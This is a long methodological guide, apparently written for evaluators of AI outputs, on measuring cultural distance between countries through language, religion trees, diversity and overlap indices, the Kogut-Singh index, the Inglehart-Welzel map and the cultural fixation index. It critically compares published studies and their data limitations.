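Official languages are an especially misleading guide to what people in former colonies learned at home. French was Senegal's official language for decades, but most Senegalese grew up speaking Wolof or another African language. A measure of shared official language therefore puts Senegal at zero distance from France, while a native-language measure puts it close to 1.

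Even a group's native language can be one it adopted recently. Fearon gives the example of Catholics in Northern Ireland, whose historical language is Gaelic but who now mostly grow up speaking English. He would have liked to account for how many generations had spoken the new language, but he admits that he decided such cases in a somewhat ad hoc way.

Linguistic distance can also greatly overstate cultural distance. Finnish and Swedish belong to different families, so the plurality distance between Finland and Sweden is 1, the same as between Finland and Japan. But Finland was part of the Swedish kingdom for about six centuries, and the two countries have similar laws, churches and schools.

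### Subtracting diversity scores

Some researchers build a "linguistic distance" out of data that measure something else. A diversity score is the probability that two people drawn at random from the same country belong to different groups. If the groups have shares p₁, p₂ and so on, the score is

F = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

A country where everyone speaks one language scores 0, and a country split 80 to 20 between two languages scores 0.32. The score does not depend on which languages people speak, so the difference between two countries' scores does not measure the distance between their languages. If everyone in one country spoke Japanese and everyone in another spoke Portuguese, both would score 0 and the difference would be 0. A religion score calculated the same way would make a wholly Buddhist country and a wholly Catholic one appear identical.

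In *Regional advantage in rugby sevens*, Delbianco, Fioravanti and colleagues (2026) examined 2,672 international matches to see whether teams play better in host countries that are close to their own or culturally similar to it. They measured linguistic and religious distance by taking the absolute difference between the published diversity scores of the team's country and the host country.

Subtracting one country's diversity score from another's can give a badly misleading distance. Fearon's ethnic diversity scores are 0.37 for Belarus and 0.36 for Cyprus, so the distance between them is 0.01, even though Belarus is mostly Belarusian with a Russian minority and Cyprus is mostly Greek with a Turkish one.

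In the rugby data, a larger difference in linguistic diversity was at first associated with worse results. After Delbianco and colleagues adjusted for the quality of both teams, it was associated with slightly better results, and religious diversity made no clear difference. They conclude that cultural similarity does not explain why some teams do better in certain places. But their measure, as they say at one point, compares how diverse two countries are, so it cannot support a conclusion about cultural similarity in general. Their better evidence is that neither sharing a main language nor sharing a main religion with the host predicted a team's results after the same adjustment.

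An evaluator who has the group shares behind the diversity scores can calculate a proper distance by multiplying each group's share in one country by its share in the other, as Mélitz and Toubal do for native languages, instead of multiplying shares within each country. A Japanese speaker and a Portuguese speaker then have no chance of sharing a native language, so the distance between their countries is 1.

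## Measuring religious distance between countries

A measure of religious distance needs each religion's share of the population in each country and a rule for how far apart any two religions are. The simplest rule counts two religions as either the same or different. A more detailed rule uses a family tree of religions, as with languages.

### The chance of sharing a religion

Economists who study trade often use an overlap index, the probability that two people drawn at random, one from each country, have the same religion. Mélitz and Toubal calculate it the same way as their native-language measure, and subtracting it from 1 again gives a distance.

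Here are three imaginary countries with the same three faiths:

| | Catholic | Lutheran | Sunni Muslim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Country B | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Country C | 10% | 10% | 80% |

For A and B, the probability is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.17, so the distance is 0.83. The distance between A and C is also 0.83, even though A and B are both overwhelmingly Christian and C is mostly Muslim.

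The index also depends heavily on how finely researchers divide religions. Mélitz and Toubal treat Catholics, Orthodox Christians, Protestants, Sunni Muslims and Shia Muslims as separate groups. If all Christians counted as one group, the distance between A and B would fall from 0.83 to 0.18.

### Counting branches on a religious tree

A tree avoids this all-or-nothing choice by allowing two religions to be partly alike. Spolaore and Wacziarg use one that the political scientists Quinn Mecham, James Fearon and David Laitin compiled in 2006. On this tree, Lutherans are five levels down: Near Eastern monotheistic religion, Christianity, Western Catholicism (which here includes Protestants), Protestant and finally Lutheran. If two religions share n branches, the distance between them is

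d = √((5 − n)/5)

Lutherans and Baptists share the first four branches, which gives √(1/5), or about 0.45.

Spolaore and Wacziarg also use a coarser tree, with at most three shared branches, so 3 replaces 5 in the formula. It follows the categories of the World Christian Database's *religions and Christian traditions*, part of a large collection of statistics on religious membership. The two trees give these distances:

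| | Finer tree: shared branches | Finer tree: distance | Coarser tree: distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lutheran and Baptist | 4 | 0.45 | 0 (both Protestant) |
| Catholic and Lutheran | 3 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Lutheran and Greek Orthodox | 2 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Sunni and Shia | 2 | 0.77 | 0 (both Muslim) |
| Sunni and Catholic | 1 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Buddhist and Catholic | 0 | 1 | 1 |

As with languages, the square root gives a lot of weight to small differences. On the finer tree, going from the same denomination to a neighbouring one adds 0.45 to the distance, while going from a distantly related religion to an unrelated one adds only 0.11.

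Some religions are on shorter branches than others. Sunni Islam is only three levels down the finer tree, so if two Sunni Muslims shared just those three branches, they would be 0.63 apart, as far as a Catholic and a Lutheran. Spolaore and Wacziarg do not say how they handle this, but they almost certainly count people of the same religion as sharing all five branches, however short their own branch is. The smallest weighted distance in their results between any two countries is 0.089, which requires an average of 4.96 shared branches. Only Protestant denominations and a few Orthodox groups reach the fifth level, and no country's population belongs almost entirely to one of them, whereas several countries are about 99 per cent Sunni.

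This rule makes sense for Sunni Islam but less so for catch-all categories. "Traditional" religion is a single entry on the finer tree, so a follower of a West African religion and a Siberian shamanist would have a distance of 0.

Spolaore and Wacziarg convert distances between religions into distances between countries with a plurality measure and a weighted one, as they do for languages. In the example above, a person from A and a person from B share 2.98 branches on average, and the weighted distance is 0.64. For A and C, the average is 1.86 branches and the distance is 0.79. Using the tree therefore gives different distances for two pairs that have the same score on the overlap index.

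Religious distances are also less tightly clustered than tree-based language distances. The weighted religious measure on the finer tree has a mean of 0.853 and a standard deviation of 0.144, while the mean for language is 0.970.

### How much the choice of tree matters

Across 11,325 country pairs, the weighted distances from the two trees correlate at 0.78, so they share about 61 per cent of their variance. The plurality distances correlate at only 0.64 and share about 41 per cent. Each tree comes with its own estimates of how many people belong to each religion, so part of the disagreement probably comes from differences in those estimates.

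Plurality measures are fragile because a small change in categories can change which group is the largest. In the United States, Protestants outnumber Catholics, but Catholics outnumber any single Protestant denomination. The plurality distance between the United States and Mexico is therefore 0.63 on the finer tree if Protestants count as one group, but 0 if each denomination counts separately, because Catholics are then the largest group in both countries.

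The choice of measure and tree can decide the outcome of a study. Spolaore and Wacziarg related religious distance to genetic distance, allowing for geography. An increase of one standard deviation in genetic distance went with an increase of 0.15 standard deviations in religious distance using the weighted measure on the finer tree, but only 0.002 using the plurality measure on the coarser tree. The coarser measures cover more countries, which may explain some of the gap.

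Spolaore and Wacziarg prefer the finer tree because it is more detailed, but most of the detail is about Christianity. The tree has eight entries for Protestants, including separate ones for Anglicans and the Church of Ireland, which is itself Anglican, but only one for Hinduism. It therefore separates European countries from each other better than it separates Asian ones. An evaluator would ideally use the weighted measure and report results for both trees.

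### Does the tree match daily life?

Religious trees plausibly contain some information about how people live, because many religions have rules about food, fasting, marriage and the day of rest, and related religions often inherit the same ones. For example, Lutherans and Baptists both rest on Sunday and celebrate Christmas.

But closeness on a tree is a poor guide to some customs. On both trees, Islam is as far from Judaism as from Catholicism, yet Muslims and Jews traditionally avoid pork and circumcise boys, while most Catholics are not required to do either. People of different religions can also share local customs. Many Christians in Kerala, in southern India, tie a pendant around the bride's neck at weddings, much as their Hindu neighbours do.

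The trees do not consistently follow the history of religions either. Buddhism began in India, but both trees place it among the Far Eastern religions, in a different branch from Hinduism. The World Christian Database describes Zoroastrianism as founded in Persia, yet the coarser tree places it among the South Asian religions.

Kyritsis, Matthews and colleagues (2022), in *Shared cultural ancestry predicts the global diffusion of democracy*, built a tree of 28 religions from historical evidence. They estimated when traditions split, so that a recent split adds less distance than an ancient one. A single tree cannot show that some religions drew on more than one older tradition, so the researchers made eight versions and averaged the distances.

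They then tested whether countries with related religions had similar levels of democracy. After allowing for language and geography, they found that religious ancestry accounted for up to 17.4 per cent of the variance in differences in democracy between countries over the past 50 years. Geographic proximity accounted for at most 1.2 per cent. Adding a variable for whether two countries had the same majority religion hardly changed the estimates, which is good evidence that the deeper branches of the tree contain useful information.

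Democracy, however, is very different from customs such as weddings and meals. Its relation with religious ancestry also became consistent only from about 1975. A relation caused by slow divergence between traditions might have appeared earlier, although fewer countries have data for earlier periods.

Economists writing for the Economic Research Forum found that Turkish firms entered export markets more easily where more of the population was Muslim. Among the other religions, the Jewish share of the population was the greatest obstacle to entry. Judaism is closer to Islam on both trees than Hinduism or Buddhism is, so neither tree would have predicted this. Relations between Turkey and Israel may partly explain the result.

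Religion may also be a weaker record of ancestry than language. Leaving out the Americas and Oceania made genetic distance a much better guide to linguistic distance, but not to religious distance. On the finer tree, the link between genetic and religious distance nearly vanished after Spolaore and Wacziarg controlled for geography. Conversion is a likely reason. It weakens the inheritance argument for religious distance, but converts may still adopt many of their new religion's customs.

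### What affiliation leaves out

All these measures use affiliation, meaning the religion people belong to or name as their own, which is a poor guide to how devout they are. Lutherans are the largest religious group in both Denmark and Namibia, so the plurality distance between the two countries is 0 on the finer tree, but a far smaller share of Danes than Namibians go to church regularly. An evaluator could add survey data on attendance or on how important religion is to people, but the measure would then cover only the countries surveyed, and wide coverage is one of the main advantages of a proxy.

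Both trees can overstate the cultural distance between believers and people without a religion, because they put people without a religion on a separate branch, at the maximum distance from every believer. People without a religion are the largest group in the Czech Republic, while Slovakia is mainly Catholic, so the plurality distance between the two countries is 1. On the finer tree, Slovakia is closer to Saudi Arabia, at a distance of 0.89. Yet Czechs and Slovaks lived in one country for most of the twentieth century, and many Czechs who have no religion still celebrate Christmas.

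The coarser tree lists atheists and other non-religious people separately. The two groups share one branch, so the distance between them is 0.82, the same as between Catholics and Muslims. That distance is hard to defend as a measure of how differently atheists and other non-religious people live.

Other researchers handle non-religious people differently. Mélitz and Toubal put everyone who isn't Buddhist, Christian, Hindu, Jewish or Muslim in a residual category labelled "atheists". If the index treats this category as a religion, it may count a Sikh and an atheist as sharing one. Kyritsis and colleagues leave atheism out because atheists do not necessarily have a common religious ancestry. But unless the remaining shares are rescaled, a mostly secular country then has weak connections with every other country, including other secular ones. When checking AI outputs about holidays or family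 life, it may be better to count non-religious people as close to the religion that was historically dominant in their country.

Affiliation data also fit East Asia badly, because many people there combine traditions. In Japan, the same family may visit a Shinto shrine at New Year and hold Buddhist funerals. But most data sources assign each person to one category, and the distances depend on which category that is. Thailand is mainly Buddhist, so on the coarser tree the plurality distance between Japan and Thailand is 0 if most Japanese count as Buddhists, 0.58 if most count as Shintoists, and 1 if most count as non-religious.

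The definition of a religious category can hide a tradition that two countries share. The World Religion Database counts only non-Chinese followers of Confucianism as "Confucianists", and most of them are in Korea. An evaluator who compared China and Korea on this category would find no overlap, although Confucian teaching began in China and influenced family life in both countries.

Official figures may be inaccurate as well. Where leaving a religion is a crime, people have good reason not to tell a census taker that they have left it. Some governments recognise only certain religions, so members of others may be listed under the wrong religion or not listed at all. Such figures make a country look more uniform than it is, and two countries that both report near-total adherence to the same religion will have a distance near zero. Estimates based on censuses can carry over these errors.

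### Which data are current

Ready-made religious distances are often based on old data. Enrico Spolaore's web page, *Research*, lists the distances he and Wacziarg computed from sources dated 2006 and 2007. Conte and colleagues' trade database otherwise has yearly data, but its index of religious proximity comes from a source published in 1999.

Outdated figures cause the largest errors where religion is changing quickly. In Brazil, the Catholic share of the population fell from about 74 per cent in 2000 to 57 per cent in 2022, while Protestant churches grew. Brazil's overlap distance from a wholly Catholic country therefore rose from 0.26 to 0.43. An evaluator who used the older figure might mark down a model for describing Brazil as it is now.

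The World Religion Database, one of the more current sources, draws on censuses and surveys and divides people into 18 categories, including the non-religious (*field definitions*, 2025). Correlates of War's *World Religion Data (v1.1)* tracks changes from 1945 to 2010 and uses its own religious tree. Some of its figures are estimates that fill gaps in the data, so an evaluator should check which values are observed.

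Independent checks on religious data are scarce. Worldmapper, a project that maps world statistics, cites a 2006 academic comparison in which the World Christian Database generally agreed with other sources. But the database's founder, David Barrett, told a journalist in 2001 that "we don't really have any rivals" and called this "the problem."

The common-religion variable in Helpman, Melitz and Rubinstein's *Estimating Trade Flows* (2008) had errors for some country pairs. The errors did not change the paper's results qualitatively. The dataset includes both the original variable and the corrected one, so anyone who reuses it needs to choose the corrected one.

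## Measuring cultural distance from survey answers

Researchers test how well geographic, linguistic and religious distance approximate cultural distance by comparing them with distances computed from people's survey answers about their own values and habits. Most of these survey distances come from either Hofstede's national scores or the World Values Survey (WVS), which began in 1981 and is repeated every few years in rounds called waves. The distance between the same two countries can vary quite a lot depending on which questions researchers include and how they combine the answers.

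### The Kogut-Singh index

The Kogut-Singh index starts from national averages. For countries j and c, the formula is

KS<sub>jc</sub> = (1/d) × Σ<sub>i</sub> (I<sub>ij</sub> − I<sub>ic</sub>)² / V<sub>i</sub>

Here I<sub>ij</sub> is country j's score on dimension i, V<sub>i</sub> is the variance of that dimension across countries, and d is the number of dimensions. The original index has four dimensions: individualism, power distance (how far people accept unequal power), masculinity (roughly, a preference for competition over care) and uncertainty avoidance. Hofstede later added long-term orientation and indulgence, so some researchers use six.

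Suppose two countries differ by 20 points on individualism, the variance of individualism is 400, and their scores on the other three dimensions are equal. The index is then (400/400)/4 = 0.25. If they differ by 40 points instead, it is 1. Doubling the gap quadruples the index because the formula squares the differences and doesn't take a square root.

A few very different pairs can therefore dominate a correlation. Values of the index also don't add up as distances along a line should. If a third country lies halfway along that 40-point gap, it is 0.25 from each of the other two, but they are 1 from each other. Taking the square root of the index solves both problems and does not affect a rank correlation.

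Country averages leave out how much people within a country differ, and taking a square root does not correct this. Brazil and Turkey score 38 and 37 on individualism and are close on most other dimensions, so the index treats them as similar. But Muthukrishna and colleagues point out that Brazilians differ from one another in their beliefs much more than Turks do. The scores are also old, since Hofstede's original surveys took place between 1967 and 1973.

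### Shenkar's criticism and the replies

Shenkar (2001), in *Cultural Distance Revisited*, argued that business researchers who use cultural distance rely on hidden assumptions. They assume it is symmetric, so a Danish firm in India should face the same obstacle as an Indian firm in Denmark. They also assume that it is stable, although cultures change, and that its effects are linear, so an extra unit of distance should matter as much between similar countries as between very different ones.

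*Distance without direction* (2012) defends the concept but accepts part of this criticism. It recommends acknowledging asymmetry and keeping the size of a difference separate from its direction. For example, two countries may both be 30 points from Italy on individualism, one scoring higher and the other lower.

*Should we distance ourselves from the cultural distance concept?* (2016) is about a flaw in most business studies of cultural distance. They include only one home country or one host country, so they cannot separate the effect of distance from the effects of the countries themselves. If a study covers only American firms and they do badly in a distant country, the cause may be the distance or slow courts that trouble firms from everywhere. AI studies that use only distance from the United States have the same weakness. A full distance matrix reduces it, because each country appears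 at many different distances.

Symmetry is the least worrying of these assumptions for an evaluator who scores how much two AI descriptions differ, because that score is also symmetric. Linearity is easy to check by comparing Pearson's r with a rank correlation. Stability is harder to check, because a model may describe a country as it is now, while the benchmark reflects the country as it was when the interviews were done.

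### Distance on the Inglehart-Welzel map

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel summarised World Values Survey answers with two scales, which Vieira, Lohmann and colleagues (2022) describe in *The interplay of migration and cultural similarity between countries*. The first runs from traditional values, which stress religion, family ties and respect for authority, to secular-rational values, which put less weight on all three. The second runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as equality, environmental protection and a say in decisions.

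Each country is a point on the map, and the distance between two countries is the length of the straight line between them:

d = √((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²)

Two countries that are 1.5 apart on one scale and 2 apart on the other have a distance of 2.5.

The map is easy to read, but its two scales cannot capture everything in the survey. Obradovich, Özak and colleagues (2022) found in *Expanding the measurement of culture with a sample of two billion humans* that it takes 11 composite scales to account for 80 per cent of the variation in WVS answers between 69 countries. Two countries can therefore be close together on the map and still disagree about a lot.

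Vieira and colleagues measured distance on the map with cosine distance rather than straight-line distance. Cosine distance compares only the directions in which two countries lie from the centre, so a country that is slightly secular and slightly self-expressive can be at zero distance from one that is extremely so. This is hard to justify for a cultural benchmark.

### Adding up differences question by question

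Spolaore and Wacziarg calculate distance directly from the answers instead of from scales. For a yes/no question, the distance between two countries is the gap between the shares of people who say yes. For a question with more than two possible answers, it is the Euclidean distance between the two sets of shares. If 50, 30 and 20 per cent of people in one country choose the three possible answers, and 20, 30 and 50 per cent do in the other, the distance is √(0.3² + 0² + 0.3²) = 0.42.

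They then rescale the distances for each question to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across all country pairs, and add up each pair's rescaled distances across questions. A negative total means the two countries are closer than the average pair.

A drawback of the rescaling is that it gives every question the same weight. Nearly everyone in every country says family is important, so countries differ by only a few percentage points on that question, and some of the difference is sampling error. After rescaling, that question counts as much as one on which countries are deeply divided.

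The WVS included 740 questions about values between 1981 and 2010, but interviewers asked many of them in only some countries. Spolaore and Wacziarg wanted to compare every pair of countries on the same questions, so they had to drop questions or countries. They kept 74 countries and 98 questions. Selecting only on availability kept them from picking questions to suit their theory. But it also favoured questions that the survey's organisers thought worth asking almost everywhere, so questions of strong local concern were more likely to be dropped.

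### The cultural fixation index

The cultural fixation index (CFST) applies the formula for F<sub>ST</sub>, a measure of genetic distance, to survey answers. It treats each question as a location in the genome and each possible answer as a gene variant. CFST is the variation between two populations divided by the total variation.

Suppose a third of population A and two thirds of population B answer yes to a question, and the populations are the same size.

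1. In the two populations together, the share who say yes is 1/2.
2. Each population's share differs from this by 1/6. The average squared difference, 1/36, is the variation between populations.
3. The total variation is the share who say yes multiplied by the share who say no: 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.
4. CFST is 1/36 divided by 1/4, which is 1/9, or 0.11.

Counting disagreements gives the same result. Two people drawn at random from the combined population give different answers half the time, while two people from the same population do so 4/9 of the time, or one ninth less often.

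If a question has more than two answers, researchers add up the between-population variation for all the answers and divide by the sum of the total variation. The overall distance between two countries is the average across questions.

In the accepted manuscript of the paper that introduced these country distances, the formula divides the sum of the squared differences by s − 1, where s is the number of populations, instead of by s. With two populations, this doubles the result, giving 0.22 in this example. It also puts two populations that give unanimous and opposite answers at a distance of 2, although the scale ends at 1 and the manuscript gives 1 for that case. The divisor is therefore almost certainly an error, at least in the formula as written.

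Other versions of the formula support 0.11. Spolaore and Wacziarg divide by the number of populations when they define F<sub>ST</sub>, and *cultFST*, a published AnthroTools function for the statistical language R, also gives 0.11. Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020) released the code for their table of distances as *Table1_Calculate_CFst-CIs*. An evaluator who wants to compare new distances with theirs should first run that code on a simple example, though the divisor does not affect correlations.

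The AnthroTools function gives more weight to the population with more respondents, so unequal sample sizes can change the result. With 1,000 people in population A and 3,000 in population B, the answers in the example give 0.086 instead of 0.11. Entering equal sizes for both populations avoids this.

### What a CFST value means

CFST is not proportional to the gap between two countries' answers. For a yes/no question where the two countries' shares of yes answers average one half, it equals the square of the gap, so a gap of 20 percentage points gives 0.04 and a gap of 40 gives 0.16. The distance of 0.150 between the United States and China would result if about 31 per cent of people in one country and 69 per cent in the other said yes to every question.

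A gap also counts for more when an answer is rare. If 45 per cent say yes in one country and 55 per cent in the other, CFST is 0.01. If nobody says yes in one country and 10 per cent do in the other, CFST is 0.05. This makes CFST sensitive to practices that are unknown in one place and uncommon in another.

All the published distances from the United States and China are below 0.3. In the Nautilus interview *The Cultural Distances Between Us*, Muthukrishna takes this to mean that people around the world have more similarities than differences. He says that a country at 0.7 from the United States would be "like a cultural Galapagos". The low values show that most disagreement is between people in the same country, but they don't prove that people agree. If people in both countries split evenly on every question, CFST is 0, even though two people picked at random would disagree about half the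 time.

Beheim and Bell (2024), in *Why cultural distance can promote*, compare CFST with R², the share of variance that a statistical model explains. They add that the formula doesn't determine whether a CFST of 0.01, 0.1 or 0.6 is large. An evaluator can interpret a distance most easily by comparing it with other distances from the same survey.

### How well CFST holds up

Muthukrishna and colleagues used answers from 170,247 people in 80 countries, collected between 2005 and 2014. To see whether their results depended on particular questions, they recalculated the distances 10,000 times, each time dropping a random half of the questions. The new distances from the United States correlated at 0.95 with the original ones, and those from China at 0.87.

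This is good evidence that the broad pattern does not depend on a handful of questions, but weaker evidence for the order of individual countries. The distances from China changed by 0.026, and many countries' distances differ by less than that. France is 0.181 from China and Sweden 0.186, so their order could easily change. The test also cannot measure the effect of subjects that the WVS omits, because every random half comes from the same survey.

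Evidence from outside the survey is harder to dismiss. In countries culturally further from the United States, people donated less blood (r = −0.50) and returned fewer lost wallets that contained no money (r = −0.53). Diplomats from those countries left more parking tickets unpaid in New York (r = 0.40). CFST therefore seems somewhat related to behavior, but countries close to the United States also tend to be rich, which may account for part of these correlations. Distance from China correlated only weakly with unpaid parking tickets (r = 0.14), and the evidence linking it to wallet returns was inconclusive.

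### Variation within countries

National distances treat each country as one population. Muthukrishna and colleagues also calculated CFST between regions, using those with at least 100 respondents. The average distance between regions was:

| | Average CFST between regions |
|---|---|
| India | 0.11 |
| European Union | 0.09 |
| China | 0.05 |
| United States | 0.01 |

On average, two Indian regions are thus further apart than India as a whole is from the United States (0.093). This is possible because combining the regions evens out their differences. A practice that is common in the north and rare in the south is moderately common in India as a whole, which may be close to the American figure. Similarly, the average distance between Chinese regions is almost as large as the distance between China and Vietnam (0.057).

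Small samples inflate these figures slightly. Two samples of 100 people from identical populations would have a CFST of about 0.005 by chance. That is trivial compared with the figure for India, but it is half of the American figure. The WVS designs its samples to represent countries, not regions, so the people interviewed in one region may come from just a few towns.

A national benchmark does not record regional differences. If a model describes weddings in Punjab and Kerala very differently, an evaluator who has only one entry for India cannot tell whether the difference is accurate.

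### Survey measures that disagree

If the Kogut-Singh index and CFST both measured cultural distance well, they should roughly agree. Muthukrishna and colleagues compared them across 59 countries:

| | Correlation with CFST from the United States | Correlation with CFST from China |
|---|---|---|
| Kogut-Singh, four dimensions | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| Kogut-Singh, six dimensions | 0.43 | 0.37 |

With the original four dimensions, the index does not predict CFST distances from China. The six-dimension version does better, probably mostly because it includes long-term orientation, the emphasis a society places on the future. Differences from China on this dimension correlate at 0.53 with CFST distance from China, but the equivalent correlation for the United States is close to zero. Muthukrishna and colleagues suggest that Western researchers may have chosen to study the traits that seemed remarkable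 to them. Chinese psychologists might have started with different traits.

Even with six dimensions, the two measures share less than a fifth of their variance in either column. The differences could come from the data as well as the formulas. Hofstede's first surveys and the WVS answers behind CFST are more than 30 years apart, and IBM employees are a narrower group than a national sample.

Measures of a single trait can disagree as well. One research team asked people directly how strictly their society enforces its norms. Another researcher inferred this from how much answers to the World Values Survey varied within each country. The two measures correlated only weakly, between 0.16 and 0.30.

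A benchmark built from one survey measure reflects only one of several definitions of cultural distance. If a model's outputs match CFST but not the Kogut-Singh index, the result reflects how the two measures differ as well as how the model behaves.

### Answering styles and translation

Muthukrishna and colleagues merged answers that point the same way, such as "very important" and "rather important", to limit the effect of different answering styles on CFST. They kept midpoints separate and allowed at most four answers per question. This merging can hide the difference between a mildly liberal country and a strongly liberal one.

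Merging does not help when people agree with a statement out of politeness, because they are still counted as agreeing. *From happiness to meaning* (2026), a review of research on well-being, reports that this habit differs systematically between cultures, as does the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. Obradovich and colleagues say that questions about religion and adultery are likely to invite such answers. If people in one country hide their real views more than people in another, the survey distance partly reflects how acceptable candour is in each country.

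Translation adds errors. WVS interviewers ask whether people consider themselves religious. The usual Chinese word for religion suggests an organised faith, so someone who regularly makes offerings to ancestors may say no. Interviewers also ask whether most people can be trusted, and "most people" may mean strangers in one country and neighbours in another. The measured distance between countries can therefore be too small or too large. Within a country such as India, where people answer in several languages, translation may also account for some of the distance between regions.

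Researchers can avoid these problems by observing what people do instead of asking them. Obradovich and colleagues built cultural distances from nearly 60,000 interests that Facebook assigns to its users based on their clicks, likes and other activity. Each interest has the same code in every language. Across 69 countries, these distances correlated moderately with WVS distances, at 0.54, which means the two measures share about 29 per cent of their variance.

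Survey error does not explain all of the remaining variance. Facebook's methods for inferring interests are not public, its users are not a representative sample, and people in China generally do not use it. The two sources also cover different things, such as interest in a football club on Facebook and moral values in the survey.

### Food, art and other missing subjects

Most WVS questions are about beliefs and priorities. *Cultural and Psychological Distance*, the Association for Psychological Science's guide to the online tool for calculating CFST, lists the dimensions into which the tool groups the questions. Nine are political, two are about sexuality and one is about arts and creativity. The survey's questions on the arts cover such things as whether people belong to an arts organisation or think it important to be creative, but not which songs they sing or what they hang on their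 walls. Some respondents have been asked whether their family went without enough food, but not what they usually eat.

Obradovich and colleagues argue that any selection of questions reflects the culture of the researchers who make it. They ask why religion should count as culture and a favourite television programme should not. The objection is fair, but including everything is also a choice, and it can let thousands of minor tastes outweigh a few important beliefs.

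Food is a useful test of how much the choice of subject affects measured cultural distance. Vieira and colleagues measured how similar 16 countries are in the food and drink that interest their Facebook users. Some results were plausible, with Britain, Australia and the United States forming one group and Argentina, Chile and Mexico another. It was less plausible that the country most similar to Russia was Indonesia.

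They then listed each country's closest neighbours by food and by position on the Inglehart-Welzel map, and divided the number of countries on both lists by the number on either. The overlap was 0.22 for the five closest countries and 0.5 for the ten closest. Vieira and colleagues consider the second figure relatively close agreement. But each country has only 15 possible neighbours, so two random rankings would give about 0.21 and 0.51. By this test, the map was no better than chance at predicting which countries have similar tastes in food. The sample is small and cosine distance may have hidden some agreement, but an evaluator checking recipes should not assume that a benchmark of values is an adequate substitute for one about food.

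Tastes in food also spread unevenly between countries. The American users were highly interested in Mexican food, while users in most other countries were less interested in American food than Americans were in the food of those countries. A symmetric distance gives each pair of countries one number, so it cannot show which country borrowed from the other.

### Missing countries

The 80 countries in the CFST data hold about 85 per cent of the world's population, but they are unevenly spread. Only 14 of Africa's 54 countries have a published distance from the United States. Kenya, Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of the Congo do not, and neither does Saudi Arabia. In the South Pacific, the data cover Australia and New Zealand but none of the island nations. Muthukrishna and colleagues expect the range of distances from the United States to grow as surveys reach more of these places.

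Researchers can fill some gaps with older interviews. *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* recalculated CFST with WVS data through the wave that began in 2017, and kept the earlier data for countries missing from the newer file. This keeps those countries in the comparison, but the distances then describe different years. If a country's values have changed quickly since its last survey, its distance from the United States may be out of date.

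## How closely geography, language and religion agree with surveys

Geographic and linguistic distance agree only weakly with survey answers. Muthukrishna and colleagues correlated several versions of geographic, linguistic and genetic distance with their survey measure, CFST. The brackets in the table contain 95 per cent confidence intervals, which indicate how precise each correlation is. If an interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no relation.

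| Proxy | Correlation with CFST from the United States | Correlation with CFST from China | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geographic, largest cities | 0.21 (−0.01 to 0.42) | 0.25 (0.02 to 0.45) | 74 |
| Geographic, capitals | 0.23 (0.00 to 0.44) | 0.25 (0.03 to 0.46) | 74 |
| Geographic, many cities, arithmetic average | 0.29 (0.06 to 0.48) | 0.26 (0.04 to 0.46) | 74 |
| Geographic, many cities, harmonic average | 0.29 (0.07 to 0.49) | 0.27 (0.05 to 0.47) | 74 |
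| Linguistic, tree-based | 0.14 (−0.17 to 0.43) | too few data | 40 |
| Linguistic, lexical | −0.17 (−0.39 to 0.08) | 0.14 (−0.10 to 0.38) | 67 (US), 65 (China) |
| Genetic, weighted | 0.21 (−0.02 to 0.42) | 0.37 (0.16 to 0.55) | 74 |
| Genetic, plurality | 0.17 (−0.07 to 0.38) | 0.38 (0.17 to 0.56) | 74 |

Each correlation uses distances from only one country. The first row, for example, gives the correlation between 74 countries' distance in kilometres from the United States and how much their survey answers differ from American ones, and then the equivalent correlation for China. Neither includes pairs such as France and Nigeria. The 74 countries and the United States form 2,775 pairs, so each correlation uses fewer than 3 per cent of them.

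Distances measured from one country can be a poor guide to distances between other countries. The United States borders only Canada and Mexico, so distances from it are little help in testing whether neighbouring countries tend to be alike. Survey distances from Britain correlate at 0.83 with those from the United States, so even two similar countries give somewhat different results.

The highest geographic correlation is 0.29, so geographic distance accounts for about 8 per cent of the variance in survey distance. Averaging over many cities gives a slightly higher correlation than using one city per country, at least for distances from the United States, but the intervals overlap almost completely. The arithmetic and harmonic averages perform almost equally well, so an evaluator can choose between them on theoretical grounds.

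Muthukrishna and colleagues expected language to be a better proxy than genes, because language is a central part of culture and people who cannot talk to each other tend to grow apart. Their correlations do not support this, but the language data have problems. The tree-based measure covers only 40 countries, and the lexical measure comes from Mélitz and Toubal's data, in which even countries with the same native language can have a proximity of 0. Unless Muthukrishna and colleagues corrected for this, Australia and Britain may have counted as linguistically far from the United States. That could explain the negative correlation, which is not clearly different from zero.

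Muthukrishna and colleagues find it reassuring that geographic and genetic distance correlate with CFST from both countries, because most of the psychological measures they tested correlate with CFST from the United States only. But they call the low correlation for genetic distance "problematic" for researchers who use it as a proxy. The second comment is easier to accept, because correlations of 0.2 or 0.3 are weak support for CFST. Many other ways of combining survey answers would probably produce them too.

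### Comparing every pair

Spolaore and Wacziarg compared all 2,628 pairs of countries with data and found a correlation of 0.27 between genetic and survey distance, which lies between the American and Chinese figures in the table. The correlation is 0.30 for questions about politics and society, 0.24 for perceptions of life and 0.22 for religion and morals, but only 0.07 for work and 0.03 for family.

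The figure for family is surprising, because family life is where one would most expect parents to pass on their values. Part of the reason may be that countries hardly differ on some of these questions, so rescaling magnifies the sampling error.

Across all 740 questions, taken one at a time, the average correlation with genetic distance was only about 0.10, and 72 per cent of the correlations were positive. About 53 per cent were both positive and statistically significant, but this share is probably too high because each country appears in many pairs, so the pairs are not independent. The total over 98 questions correlates more strongly with genetic distance than a typical single question does, probably because random errors partly cancel out.

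When Spolaore and Wacziarg added kilometres, latitude, longitude, borders, coastlines and islands to genetic distance, the share of variance in survey distance they could explain rose from 7 to 14 per cent. Survey distance is a whole standard deviation lower for countries that share a border and about a third of a standard deviation lower for countries that share a sea. The coefficient on kilometres is slightly negative, probably because kilometres overlap with latitude and longitude. Contact between neighbours therefore seems to matter more than distance itself, but 86 per cent of the variance remains unexplained.

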